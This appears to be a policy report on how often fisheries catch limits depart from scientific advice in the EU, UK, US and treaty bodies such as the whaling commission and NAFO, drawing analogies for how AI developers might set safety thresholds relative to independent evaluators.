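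More recent EU figures show further improvement. ClientEarth found that, for stocks the EU manages alone or shares with the UK, the share of catch limits above scientific advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. FishSec's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities* (2025) reports that this share peaked at 71% in 2016. By 2024 the average limit was 3% below the advice, partly because governments had set some limits well below it. The UK, for example, has pushed for lower limits on sandeels to leave food for seabirds.

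The UK's official figures are less encouraging. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) assessed 79 catch limits for 2026. They judged 31 (39%) to be consistent with scientific advice and 46 to be inconsistent, and could not score the other two. The number consistent with advice had risen from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, so the fall to 31 reversed more than half of that gain.

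| Source | Limits covered | Share above advice | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | EU, 2001–2015 | About 70% throughout | 20% (33% falling to 7%) |
| Carpenter | EU, 2001–2019 | About 60% (80% falling to 50%) | 39% falling to 10% |
| The Pew Charitable Trusts | EU, 2019 | 41% | Not given |
| ClientEarth | EU and EU–UK, 2020–2024 | 48% falling to 24% | 20% above falling to 3% below |
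| Gilmour and Bell | Negotiated by the UK, 2026 | 58% failed, some of them for other reasons | Not given |

Overfishing has also declined. The European Commission reports in *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) that the share of assessed north-east Atlantic stocks that were overfished fell from 67.5% in 2003 to 31% in 2024. It credits limits set in line with scientific advice, among other measures. It also puts the 2023 share at 20%, so either overfishing rose sharply in one year or the estimates are unstable. However, FishSec cites a 2025 paper in *Science* which found that 69% of the greater North Sea stocks with available data were still too small in 2022 to produce their maximum sustainable yield.

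### Why the counts disagree

ClientEarth found that 24% of catch limits exceeded scientific advice in 2024. For the same year, the UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (2024) failed 41 of 79 limits (52%), passed 36 and could not score two. The two lists of stocks overlap but differ. ClientEarth left out stocks that several countries negotiate together, such as mackerel, and these are some of the hardest to agree on.

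The UK's scoring is also stricter. It fails any limit above the advice and applies a second test to many of the others. A limit fails this test if international catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years with data, unless the negotiators had agreed on measures to prevent such overshoots. It also fails if the countries involved have not agreed how to share the catch. All three limits for ling in 2026 were in line with the advice, but they failed because catches had exceeded the advice in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

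Other failures involve tiny amounts of fish. Gilmour and Bell failed the limit for small-eyed ray because a new clause let boats take an extra 5.15 tonnes in a neighbouring area. In a simple count of passes and failures, that limit counts the same as the one for mackerel, which exceeded the advice by 124,653 tonnes. Seven limits that had passed in 2025 failed in 2026. Three were the ling limits, three failed because of small clauses like the one for ray, and only the limit for megrim, a flatfish, failed because the tonnages themselves were too high. The UK's worse score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that ministers became more willing to ignore scientists.

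The strict method can also reveal an excess that a simple comparison would miss. For pollack, ICES advised that commercial boats and recreational anglers together should take no more than 3,310 tonnes in 2026. Negotiators set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave commercial boats the remaining 2,317, so the total matched the advice. But anglers had recently been catching about 1,559 tonnes a year. If they continue at that rate, the total will be 17% above the advice. The negotiators agreed on new controls for anglers, but Gilmour and Bell found no evidence that these would reduce the catch enough.

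According to a minister's statement on the UK Parliament website, the UK accepted limits above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks in its 2026 talks with the EU, which covered more than 70 limits. That is about a quarter, much closer to ClientEarth's result than to the UK's own scoring. The simpler counts better measure whether decision-makers adopt the advice, while the UK's scoring is more useful for judging whether the whole system will keep catches within the advised levels.

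### Thin data and zero-catch advice

Decision-makers set catch limits above ICES's precautionary advice more often than above its advice on maximum sustainable yield. In 2024, ClientEarth found that limits followed the advice for 80% of fully assessed stocks but only 56% of those with precautionary advice. For 2026, Gilmour and Bell found 47% and 15%, respectively. For 2019, Pew found that one cod limit was about five times the precautionary advice and two pollack limits were about four times the advice.

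One likely reason is that uncertain advice is easier to dispute. A minister facing angry fishers can point out that scientists don't know how many fish there are and that the stock might be healthier than they fear. EU law also set maximum sustainable yield as its target, which put more pressure on ministers over stocks where ICES could calculate it. Pew argued that uncertainty should make ministers more careful. The precautionary rules are meant to ensure this, because a stock that scientists can't assess properly may also be in worse condition than it seems.

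To keep other fisheries open, ministers set a small bycatch limit for cod even though ICES has advised against catching any. Trawlers fishing for haddock will usually catch some cod, which they have to land and count against their quota. If the cod limit were zero, the first cod in the net would in principle end the haddock season. Fisheries managers call cod a "choke" species in this situation.

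The EU and UK defend this approach in the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*, where they agree to look "beyond single stock catch advice" when boats catch several species together. They have a point, because a zero limit wouldn't necessarily save cod if crews threw them back dead. But a bycatch limit makes sense only if boats are also learning to avoid the depleted stock. When ministers set five such limits for 2019, they promised plans to reduce bycatch. Five years later, ClientEarth reported that effective measures were still lacking, and that most of the limits that had exceeded the advice in every year of its study were for depleted bycatch stocks. In 2024, 46% of limits for bycatch stocks were above the advice, compared with 9% of limits for target stocks.

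These two problems often overlap, since many bycatch stocks also have poor data. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

### Mackerel and rival shares

Countries can also exceed the advice after they have all accepted it. If three countries accept an advised total catch of 100 tonnes but can't agree how to divide it, they might set themselves quotas of 50, 40 and 35 tonnes. Their boats could then catch 125 tonnes without any country exceeding its own quota.

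Countries fishing the north-east Atlantic have for years declared national quotas that add up to more than the total they agreed. Gilmour and Bell note that this happened with blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring in 2026. At talks in London in October 2026, the countries accepted ICES's figures for 2027, about 1.06 million tonnes of blue whiting and 588,000 tonnes of herring, but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*, a Russian trade report.

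For mackerel, combined national quotas led to catches averaging 39% above scientific advice over 15 years, according to *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* by the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries. By September 2025 the stock had shrunk below the level at which it can reliably replenish itself, and ICES advised cutting the catch to 174,357 tonnes, 70% below its advice for 2025 and 77% below the 755,143 tonnes it expected boats to catch that year. Even with the advised catch, the stock had a 50% chance of being below the danger level in 2027, according to the forecast in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*.

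The 299,010 tonnes that the four countries adopted also came from ICES's scientists. PelAC (2026), an advisory council for these fisheries, explains that ICES's working group and its drafting group disagreed about how many young fish would join the stock. Data for 2014 to 2024 gave an advised catch of 299,010 tonnes. The drafting group asked for data from 2017 onwards, when fewer young fish had survived, which reduced the figure to 174,357 tonnes. The Faroe Islands could therefore claim that the higher total followed an ICES principle (WeAreAquaculture, *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*).

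That defence has some merit, since the higher figure was more than a political compromise. But ICES had considered both figures and chosen the lower one as its advice. The agreement "noted" that advice but gave no reason for departing from it. In the agreement, the countries also asked ICES to study the effects of catches consistently 10%, 20% or 30% above the advised level, much less than the 71.5% excess they had just adopted.

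The four countries gave themselves 79.45% of the total, as the table shows.

| Country | Share of total | Tonnes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Left for everyone else | 20.55% | 61,447 |

The four countries' mackerel quotas for 2026 came to about 237,600 tonnes, 36% more than ICES had advised for all countries together. The EU, Greenland and Russia also fish for mackerel, so the total catch could stay within the advice only if the four countries caught much less than their quotas allowed.

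The EU at first followed ICES's advice when it set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025). The Commission also warned that the four-country deal threatened the stock's long-term survival, as *European Commission warns of ‘irreversible damage’* reported. But this left EU boats facing a much larger cut than their competitors. In February, Ireland and five other member states called for a "rigorous defence" of EU fisheries in a note, *Rigorous defence of EU fisheries essential in pivotal Coastal States mackerel consultations* (Council of the EU, 2026). On 30 March the EU replaced its stricter limit with the same 48% cut as the four countries, according to Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic*.

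The 2026 catch probably exceeded even the higher total. In September 2026, ICES published its advice for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported a 102% increase to just under 352,000 tonnes, because the spawning stock had risen back above the precautionary limit. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported the same advice as an 11% cut. Both can be right, because ICES compares new advice with both the previous year's advice and the expected catch. If 352,000 tonnes is 11% less than the expected catch, boats were on course to take about 395,000 tonnes in 2026.

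On that estimate, the catch was about 221,000 tonnes above the advice. About 125,000 tonnes came from setting the total above the advice, and 96,000 from catching more than the total. Some of that 96,000 may have been within the rules, because the four countries let each other carry over up to 10% of an unused quota and borrow up to 10% from the following year, and the remaining countries set their own quotas.

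ICES's larger catch advice for 2027 may mean that the original warning was too pessimistic. The extra catch could still have done harm, because the stock might have recovered further without it, and ICES revises its estimates as new data arrive.

Governments have been more willing to enforce the limit they agreed on than the one scientists advised. In June 2026, the EU, UK and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

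### Drug approvals and clean air

Fishing may be an unusual case, since ministers face intense pressure from a small industry and fish cross borders. The pattern is different in drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but doesn't have to follow their advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the agency departed from 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee.

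*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's decisions matched 88% of the votes, but in this study most departures were approvals after a negative vote. The agency approved 97% of drugs after a favourable vote and about a third after a negative one. The studies may conflict partly because they treat timing differently. If the FDA rejects a drug after a negative vote and approves it years later on new evidence, one researcher could count that as agreement and another as a departure.

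In both studies, the FDA followed its advisers in roughly eight or nine cases out of ten, far more often than EU ministers followed ICES in the 2000s. The FDA has different incentives. A minister who cuts a quota angers voters at once, while an FDA official who approves a harmful drug may be blamed later. A drug company also has to prove its case before it can sell anything, so the agency is cautious by default.

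Air pollution limits depart much further from scientific advice than fishing quotas do. The table compares the World Health Organization's (WHO) 2005 and 2021 guidelines for pollutant concentrations in outdoor air with the legal limits in the EU's 2008 and 2024 air-quality directives. All figures are annual averages in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Pollutant | WHO 2005 | WHO 2021 | EU limit now | EU limit from 2030 | Excess over WHO 2021, now and from 2030 |
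|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 400%, then 100% |
| Coarser particles (PM10) | 20 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 167%, then 33% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 300%, then 100% |

The EU's limit for nitrogen dioxide matched the WHO's guideline until 2021, when the WHO cut its guideline from 40 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre because of new evidence of harm at low concentrations. EU law did not change, so the limit was then 300% above the guideline. The EU limits for particles (PM2.5 and PM10) that take effect in 2030 match the guidelines the WHO published 25 years earlier.

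These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for fish. The WHO bases its guidelines on health and leaves governments to weigh the cost and difficulty of meeting them, and it offers looser interim targets for places with dirty air. ICES, by contrast, recommends a catch that boats could keep to the following year. But in both cases limits are slow to change when the science does, so a limit that once matched the advice can become badly outdated.

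### What carries over to AI developers

The percentages from fisheries don't carry over to AI thresholds. A quota is an amount, so setting it 20% above the advice allows 20% more fish to be caught, and a country can sometimes make up for that by catching less the next year. But if a developer waits to add safeguards until a model succeeds at a dangerous task 24% of the time, instead of the advised 20%, the model is not necessarily 20% more dangerous. The delay might do no harm, or it might give one attacker the help he needs. The developer also can't recall a model's weights once someone has stolen them.

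The conditions that lead decision-makers to depart from advice are more likely to be similar. Ministers departed further when the recommended cut was large, and developers likewise seem readier to fix a jailbreak than to postpone a launch. Competition also has similar effects. The EU dropped its stricter mackerel limit less than four months after its neighbours adopted a looser one, and OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. A shared AI threshold could have the same problem as a shared catch if each company interpreted it in its own favour.

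The comparison with AI developers is weaker when evidence is uncertain. Ministers often set limits above the advised level when the advice was based on limited data, and evaluators who get a few days to test a model produce findings that are just as easy to dispute. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have been more cautious when their own evidence was uncertain, though they might not be if caution meant cancelling a release.

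In all three fields, a public authority sets the limit and someone else has to obey it. Fishing crews lobby ministers but don't set their own catch limits, and drug companies can't overrule the FDA. A frontier developer sets the limit it has to obey, and it earns the revenue if the release goes ahead. This gives it a stronger motive to depart from outside advice than a minister or regulator has. But a developer can act without negotiating with two dozen governments, and it may suffer directly if its model causes a disaster.

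Fisheries ministers also receive a published catch recommendation for each stock, from the same body and on a regular schedule. Outsiders could therefore measure the gap between advised and adopted limits for two decades and name the countries that benefited most. AI evaluators don't publish an advised limit for each dangerous capability, so nobody can yet calculate how far developers' thresholds depart from independent advice.

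## Does making scientific advice legally binding close the gap?

Since 2006, US federal law has barred fishery managers from setting a catch limit above the scientists' recommendation, whereas European ministers can set quotas above the scientific advice. The US rule is the closest existing test of what might happen if an AI evaluator's threshold became binding on developers. Catches still exceeded the legal limit for about 9% of stocks in 2024, and anyone who wants a larger catch now has a reason to press scientists to recommend a higher limit.

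### From the overfishing limit to the catch limit

The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 governs fishing in US federal waters. Eight regional councils manage the fisheries with NOAA Fisheries, a federal agency. Each council includes government officials and people from the fishing industry, and appoints a scientific and statistical committee to advise it.

The statute, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, requires each council to set annual catch limits that "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of its committee or of a peer review process that the council sets up with the Secretary of Commerce. The same statute also calls the committees' recommendations "advisory in nature". The two provisions are compatible if the committee's figure is a ceiling. A council can choose a lower limit for economic or social reasons, but not a higher one.

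NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes the steps from the science to the legal limit. The tonnages in the table below are invented.

| Step | Who decides | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit: the year's catch at the highest sustainable rate of fishing | Scientists who assess the stock | 1,000 |
| Acceptable biological catch: the overfishing limit minus a margin for scientific uncertainty | The scientific committee | 850 |
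| Annual catch limit: the legal maximum | The council | 800 |
| Annual catch target: an optional lower figure, in case managers can't control the catch precisely | The council | 760 |

The committee's 850 tonnes is the scientific advice, and the council's 800 is the adopted limit. Suppose boats catch 880 tonnes. They have exceeded the adopted limit by 80 tonnes and the advice by 30, but they are still 120 tonnes below the overfishing limit. The formula used earlier for AI thresholds splits the 30-tonne excess in the same way:

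880 − 850 = (800 − 850) + (880 − 800)

The law forbids setting the limit above the scientific advice, so the first bracket cannot be positive. The second bracket measures compliance, which depends on the boats and on how closely managers watch them. According to NOAA Fisheries, councils often set the limit equal to the advice (the acceptable biological catch), in which case every tonne caught over the limit is also a tonne over the advice.

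The law requires councils to have measures that keep catches within the limit, according to guidelines reproduced by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2017). Licensed buyers report the fish they buy from commercial boats. When the total nears the limit, managers can close the fishery, and they can deduct any catch over the limit from the next season's quota. Managers may average several years of data when they report on the state of a stock, but NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* explains that they can't use the average to justify a future limit that would allow overfishing.

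### Overfishing since the rule

The new limits took effect in stages. A rule proposed by NOAA Fisheries (NMFS) called for them by 2010 in fisheries where overfishing was occurring and by 2011 in all others.

In US statistics, a fish stock is "subject to overfishing" if boats are catching it too fast, and "overfished" if too few fish are left. A lower catch limit quickly reduces overfishing, but an overfished stock can take decades to recover.

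In 2017, 30 of 317 stocks (9%) were subject to overfishing, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018). NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports 23 of 372 (6%). It also lists 51 once-overfished stocks that have grown back to their target size since 2000. But 42 of the 263 stocks with a known population status (16%) were still overfished.

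These shares leave out many stocks. NOAA Fisheries manages 522, and at the end of 2024 it didn't know whether 150 of them were subject to overfishing or whether 259 were overfished. But it did know the status of nearly nine in ten of the stocks that fishers target most.

Rebuilding has also been uneven. The environmental group Ocean Conservancy counts 52 rebuilt stocks by the end of 2025, but its report *Drifting Off Course* (2026) cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling populations. Fishing may not be the only cause, because warmer water, damaged habitat or a shortage of prey can also keep a stock small.

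About 91% of stocks stayed within their annual catch limits in 2024. Not all of the other 9% were subject to overfishing, because the margins built into the limits can absorb a small excess. Sometimes the margins are too small, as with blueline tilefish off the south-eastern coast, where boats exceeded the limit by enough that NOAA Fisheries put the stock on its overfishing list.

Recreational fishing is especially hard to keep within a limit. Anglers take their catch home instead of selling it to licensed buyers, so managers have to estimate the total from surveys. In some fisheries, anglers routinely exceed their share of the limit, according to Ocean Conservancy. Anglers are entitled to most of the catch for several popular stocks in the south-east, including 80% of the greater amberjack in the Gulf.

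### How much credit the rule deserves

Much of the best evidence concerns a major reform that came before the 2006 ceiling. In 1996, Congress required councils to rebuild overfished stocks, normally within ten years.

*Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus, 2025) compares US and European fish stocks from 1990 to 2016, selecting those that had fallen below a scientific danger threshold. Europe had similar fisheries but no comparable rebuilding requirement for most of that time. Six to ten years after falling below the threshold, US stocks in rebuilding plans were on average 52% larger than they would have been had they followed the European pattern. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 16% to 100%.

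A second comparison is between the same American stocks before and after the 1996 law. Stocks that fell below the threshold had kept declining before the law, but afterwards they roughly doubled within five to ten years. Fishing technology, demand and the climate had all changed between the two periods, so the European comparison is more convincing. Frank and Oremus estimate that at least 69% of the rebuilt stocks were worth more over the long run than they would have been without a rebuilding plan, even after counting the income fishers lost while catches were low.

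The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. *The requirement to rebuild US fish stocks* (Oremus, Suatoni and Sewell, 2014), an earlier paper in *Marine Policy*, had similar results. The start of a rebuilding plan was significantly associated with a larger population in 19 of 44 stocks, and with a smaller one in none. The paper had no comparison group, so some of those stocks might have recovered anyway.

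Neither study isolates the effect of the 2006 ceiling. Catch limits became binding for most stocks in 2010, so they overlap with Frank and Oremus's data for only a few years, and the rebuilding plans were in effect at the same time. Their results indirectly support the ceiling, because stocks recovered more strongly where boats kept to the catch limits and where managers left a larger safety margin. The policy worked less well in New England, where boats often exceeded the limits. The ceiling probably helped, but nobody can credit it with the whole improvement since the 1990s.

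### Europe's deadline and the courts

In 2013 the EU chose a different kind of legal rule. Its reformed Common Fisheries Policy required fishing pressure on each stock to fall to the level of maximum sustainable yield by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest. The law set an objective and a deadline, but ministers still chose the quotas. They could exceed the catch ICES advised for a particular year and argue that they were still moving towards the objective.

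Ministers moved closer to the advice in the years around the deadline. That timing is consistent with the law having caused the change but doesn't prove it. But four years after the deadline, about a quarter of the limits were above the advice. A US council couldn't lawfully have adopted those limits.

Before the 2006 ceiling, judges had to work out how much risk the law allowed. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court ruled against the government's 1999 quota for summer flounder because it had only an 18% chance of keeping fishing to the target rate, and the court required at least 50%. Someone challenging a quota today could instead compare the council's figure with the committee's.

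The EU's Court of Justice gave ministers more leeway. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, challenged several 2020 quotas for depleted stocks for which ICES had advised no catch. In January 2024 the court upheld the quotas, accepting that ministers had some discretion over fish that boats catch unintentionally, because a zero limit could close fisheries for healthier stocks. The 2020 deadline therefore did not make ICES's advice a binding limit for those stocks.

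A strict ceiling for each stock would rule out such exceptions. But the discretion to make them also lets ministers put off a painful cut, and a court will struggle to tell a legitimate exception from a delay.

### Where the pressure goes

Suppose the council in the example above wants a limit of 900 tonnes, but its committee has advised 850. In Europe, ministers could adopt 900 and explain themselves afterwards. A US council needs the committee to advise at least 900 first. The committee could get there by cutting its uncertainty margin from 15% to 10%. It could also keep the margin and accept a new stock model that raises the overfishing limit to 1,060 tonnes, which gives an advised catch of 901. In both cases, the council could then legally adopt 900, although the fish stock may be no larger than before.

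The council appoints the scientific committee whose advice limits it. In a past survey cited by Ocean Conservancy, more than 90% of council members believed they represented a particular sector of the fishing industry. Committee members must have strong scientific credentials and disclose their financial interests in fishing, but the statute's rule against voting on decisions that affect one's own finances covers only council decisions. Councils could therefore pick sympathetic scientists, though this isn't evidence that any has done so. The arrangement is still defensible, because local experts know the stocks and the committees normally have to meet in public and keep detailed minutes, which would make a biased choice fairly visible.

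**Adjusting the uncertainty margin.** The size of the margin depends on a formula called a control rule, according to slides by the Regional Fishery Management Councils. Frank and Oremus describe a Mid-Atlantic rule that sets fishing at 75% of the maximum sustainable rate while a stock is healthy, and lower once it falls below a threshold. Managers choose the formula in advance, which makes it harder to bargain over the margin each time a stock needs a cut, though they can still bargain over the formula. The government revised its guidance on control rules and added flexibility to rebuilding plans in 2016 (Federal Register, 2016). Fishers have a fair argument for smaller margins, because they lose income on each tonne held back for uncertainty, and the stock may turn out to be healthy. However, stocks with larger margins recovered better.

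People can dispute a stock model because a scientist estimating a fish population has to choose which years of data to use and how many young fish to expect. In the dispute over north-east Atlantic mackerel, ICES's two figures differed because they used different starting years. Under a US-style ceiling, the higher limit would have been lawful if the scientists had chosen the longer data series.

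US quotas can also rise very quickly. NOAA Fisheries' *Administration Commercial Fishing Industry Wins* lists an increase of nearly 1,200% in the commercial quota for Atlantic mackerel. This increase may be consistent with the science. NOAA had taken the stock off its overfishing list in 2023, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported, and a quota that starts very low can grow enormously in percentage terms. But to judge such an increase, outsiders have to examine the assessment behind it, because checking whether the limit is below the advice isn't enough.

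Fishers also sometimes have good reason to challenge a model. Frank and Oremus note that critics have found stock assessments in New England inaccurate, and that many fishers there don't trust the managers. When scientists' advice is binding, any errors in it are binding too, so a process that never let anyone contest a model would protect the committee from pressure but leave the model's mistakes in place.

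Since early 2025, NOAA Fisheries has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees, according to Ocean Conservancy. These budget cuts may not have been meant to weaken catch limits, but they affect the scientific advice that the limits depend on. Fewer surveys don't necessarily lead to higher quotas, because more uncertainty should mean a wider safety margin, but they can delay a warning. In the Gulf of Alaska, scientists surveyed seabed fish only every other year and were slow to notice a decline in Pacific cod, which ended in a collapse and the closure of the fishery.

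A council can avoid setting an annual catch limit for a stock by classing it as an "ecosystem component species". Ocean Conservancy reports that West Coast managers are removing 35 groundfish stocks from federal management and moving another 18 into this category. NOAA Fisheries and the councils say they lack the time and resources to manage every stock. That is plausible, since NOAA Fisheries has 522 stocks and completed 180 stock assessments in 2024, and a species that hardly anyone fishes for may not need a limit every year. Ocean Conservancy objects that nobody knows how the change will affect the fish, and that many states are poorly equipped to take over their management.

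Officials have also considered special permits that would allow extra fishing for South Atlantic red snapper outside the usual rules. Such permits can let managers test a different season or a better way of counting the catch. But Ocean Conservancy warns that these could allow catches far above limits that are already at the maximum sustainable level. In that case, the actual catch would exceed the scientific advice even though the written limit still matched it.

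Opponents can also try to change the law. The Magnuson-Stevens Act has been due for renewal since 2013, and a failed 2018 bill would have loosened its rebuilding rules to meet the short-term needs of fishing communities. Critics called the bill the "Empty Oceans Act". Supporters of more flexibility argue that some stocks would recover naturally, so strict plans may impose needless costs. The move to Congress suggests that the rules do constrain someone, and it has kept the dispute public.

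Delays can weaken the system without any change in the law. NOAA must report to Congress on the state of fish stocks each year, usually in spring. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) reported that NOAA had not released the 2024 report by late October 2025, though the agency has since published it. Ocean Conservancy also warned that late regulations can let boats keep fishing above sustainable limits, since the old limit stays in force until the new one is ready.

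### An AI evaluator's threshold as a legal ceiling

No AI evaluator has the power that scientific committees have in US fishing, so any lesson for AI is an inference. Suppose a law barred a developer from setting a looser threshold than an evaluator recommended. The evaluator believes that a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a task 25% of the time, subtracts five percentage points for uncertainty, and recommends 20%. The developer could no longer set the threshold at 40%, as it did in the earlier example, but it would have a strong incentive to argue that the five-point margin was excessive, that the task was unrealistic, or that a model used only inside the company should not count.

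Some of these arguments would be right, because a badly designed test could hold back a harmless model, just as a bad assessment can close a healthy fishery. The US record suggests setting the margin before anyone knows a particular model's score, publishing the reasons for any later change, and requiring anyone who wants an exemption to justify it. It also suggests that who appoints and pays the evaluator would matter much more once its advice was binding.

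A legal ceiling would also do little without independent measurement. Fishery managers can only estimate how much anglers catch, and US catch limits have proved harder to enforce for anglers than for commercial boats. A developer that tests its own model is more like an angler, since a weak test could fail to show that the model had already passed the ceiling.

Even so, the US councils show that an industry can help set its own limits under a ceiling it doesn't control. By analogy, developers could keep writing their safety frameworks and choosing their safeguards, as long as they could not set a threshold looser than the evaluator's.

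## What happens when a party can object to a limit?

Governments that fish together under a treaty can often exempt themselves from a catch limit, whereas a US fishery council cannot exempt itself from the ceiling its scientists set. Under such a treaty, a commission of member governments adopts a limit by majority vote and notifies every member. Any member can then object in writing within a fixed period, often 60 or 90 days. The limit binds the other members, but not the objector unless the objector withdraws its objection.

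This objection procedure exists because no government has to join a fisheries treaty, and one that fears losing votes might stay out or leave. The right to object keeps it in the treaty and bound by the other rules. It also lets the majority adopt a stricter limit than the most reluctant member would accept. But the members with the most to gain from ignoring a limit are also the most likely to object.

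Suppose ten countries each catch 100 tonnes of a fish, and scientists advise cutting the total from 1,000 tonnes to 600. If all ten must agree and one refuses anything below 900, the limit will be 900. If a majority can instead limit each country to 60 tonnes, and the same country exempts itself by objecting, it still catches 100 tonnes while the other nine together catch 540. The total is 640 tonnes, slightly above the advice but far below 900.

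The result is worse if the objector is large. If one country catches 500 of the 1,000 tonnes and objects, the others cut their catch from 500 to 300 and the total is 800. If the objector responds by raising its own catch to 650, the total is 950, more than the weak limit everyone would have accepted. Frontier AI has few large developers, so a single objector could matter a great deal. An objector's dangerous model could also do serious harm even if every other developer complied.

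### Whaling and the free right to object

Members of the International Whaling Commission can object to a whaling limit for any reason. They don't have to explain the objection, adopt a limit of their own or submit to a review. Fifteen governments, including those of Norway and the Soviet Union, signed the commission's founding treaty in 1946 (U.S. Government, 1948). The treaty requires the commission to base its limits on scientific findings and to consider the interests of the whaling industry.

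A new limit normally takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies its members. If a member objects in that time, the limit is delayed by another 90 days for everyone, so that the others can decide whether to object too. According to United Nations treaty records, the commission sent out a set of amendments on 6 July 1971, and most of them took effect on 5 October. Japan and the Soviet Union objected to one, which took effect for the other members on 3 January 1972. The delay lets a country avoid being bound by a limit that its rivals have escaped, but it also gives more members time to object.

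In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, setting catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* show that it left the provision unchanged in 1998.

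Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own quotas. It is still a member of the commission, and its hunt doesn't break the moratorium because the moratorium doesn't bind Norway. The International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) notes that Russia continued the Soviet Union's membership. Russia also kept the Soviet objection but has not resumed commercial whaling.

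Japan withdrew its objection in the late 1980s after the United States threatened to cut its access to American fishing grounds. It kept hunting whales under a separate exemption for scientific research. In 2019 it left the commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Iceland had not objected in 1982, and the deadline had long passed when it wanted an exemption. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement by which a country joining a treaty excludes itself from part of it. Several members disputed the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The deadline therefore did little to restrain a country willing to leave and rejoin.

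The contrast between Norway and Japan gives some support to the idea that opt-outs keep members in a treaty. But Japan stayed for three decades after giving up its objection, probably in part because of the research exemption. Japan had a legal right to keep its objection but withdrew it under economic pressure from the United States, which shows that outside pressure can work where the treaty itself has no remedy.

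### Halibut and the reform of NAFO

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing in international waters off Canada's east coast. Its original treaty also let members object freely. David Balfour, a Canadian official, told a parliamentary committee that a member could object and set its own quota, which it could then "either abide by or disregard", according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. In the 1980s, the EU repeatedly objected and set itself larger quotas than NAFO had given it.

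An objection led to a confrontation in 1995. NAFO members had divided a quota for Greenland halibut and given the EU a much smaller share than it wanted. The EU objected and announced a larger quota for itself. In March, Canadian officers fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters and seized it. Canada and the EU reached a settlement in April that included new shares and stricter inspections. The treaty allowed the EU's objection but gave Canada no quick way to challenge it, and Canada resorted to force.

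NAFO members agreed on a reform in September 2007. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (2013), written to seek the US Senate's approval, describes revised rules on objections and a new procedure for settling disputes. The reform took effect on 18 May 2017, almost ten years after members agreed on it, according to a European Commission proposal.

An objector must now explain its reasons, and an ad hoc panel can examine them. Balfour thought this would expose weak objections to the public and force a government to defend them. Before submitting an objection to NAFO, the European Commission also asks the relevant bodies of the EU's Council, which represents the member states, to endorse it. That gives other governments a chance to stop a weak objection.

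Earl Wiseman, a critic of the reform, told Canadian members of parliament that the new procedure was "not binding in any way at all". By his account, after the panel reports, the members need a two-thirds vote to adopt a changed measure (openparliament.ca). If the objector dislikes the new measure, it can object again and the process starts over. Other members could take the dispute to an international tribunal, but that would take years. Gerry Byrne, a member of parliament, also understood the rules to let an objector "continue to fish unilaterally" after the panel had reported (openparliament.ca).

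Wiseman's criticism is strong because a catch limit usually lasts a year, so an objector doesn't need to win if it can keep the case going until the year ends. Publicity may still deter a government that cares about its reputation, but probably not one that has already decided the catch is worth the public criticism.

### An objection with conditions

Fisheries experts criticised free objection before the NAFO reform took effect. A 2010 review of the world's five tuna commissions, quoted in GTA, TUPA and WWF's *IOTC Objections Report* (2023), called the procedure at the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission "weak and out-dated". The review pointed to newer treaties that allow objections only for specific reasons or require the objector to take equivalent measures.

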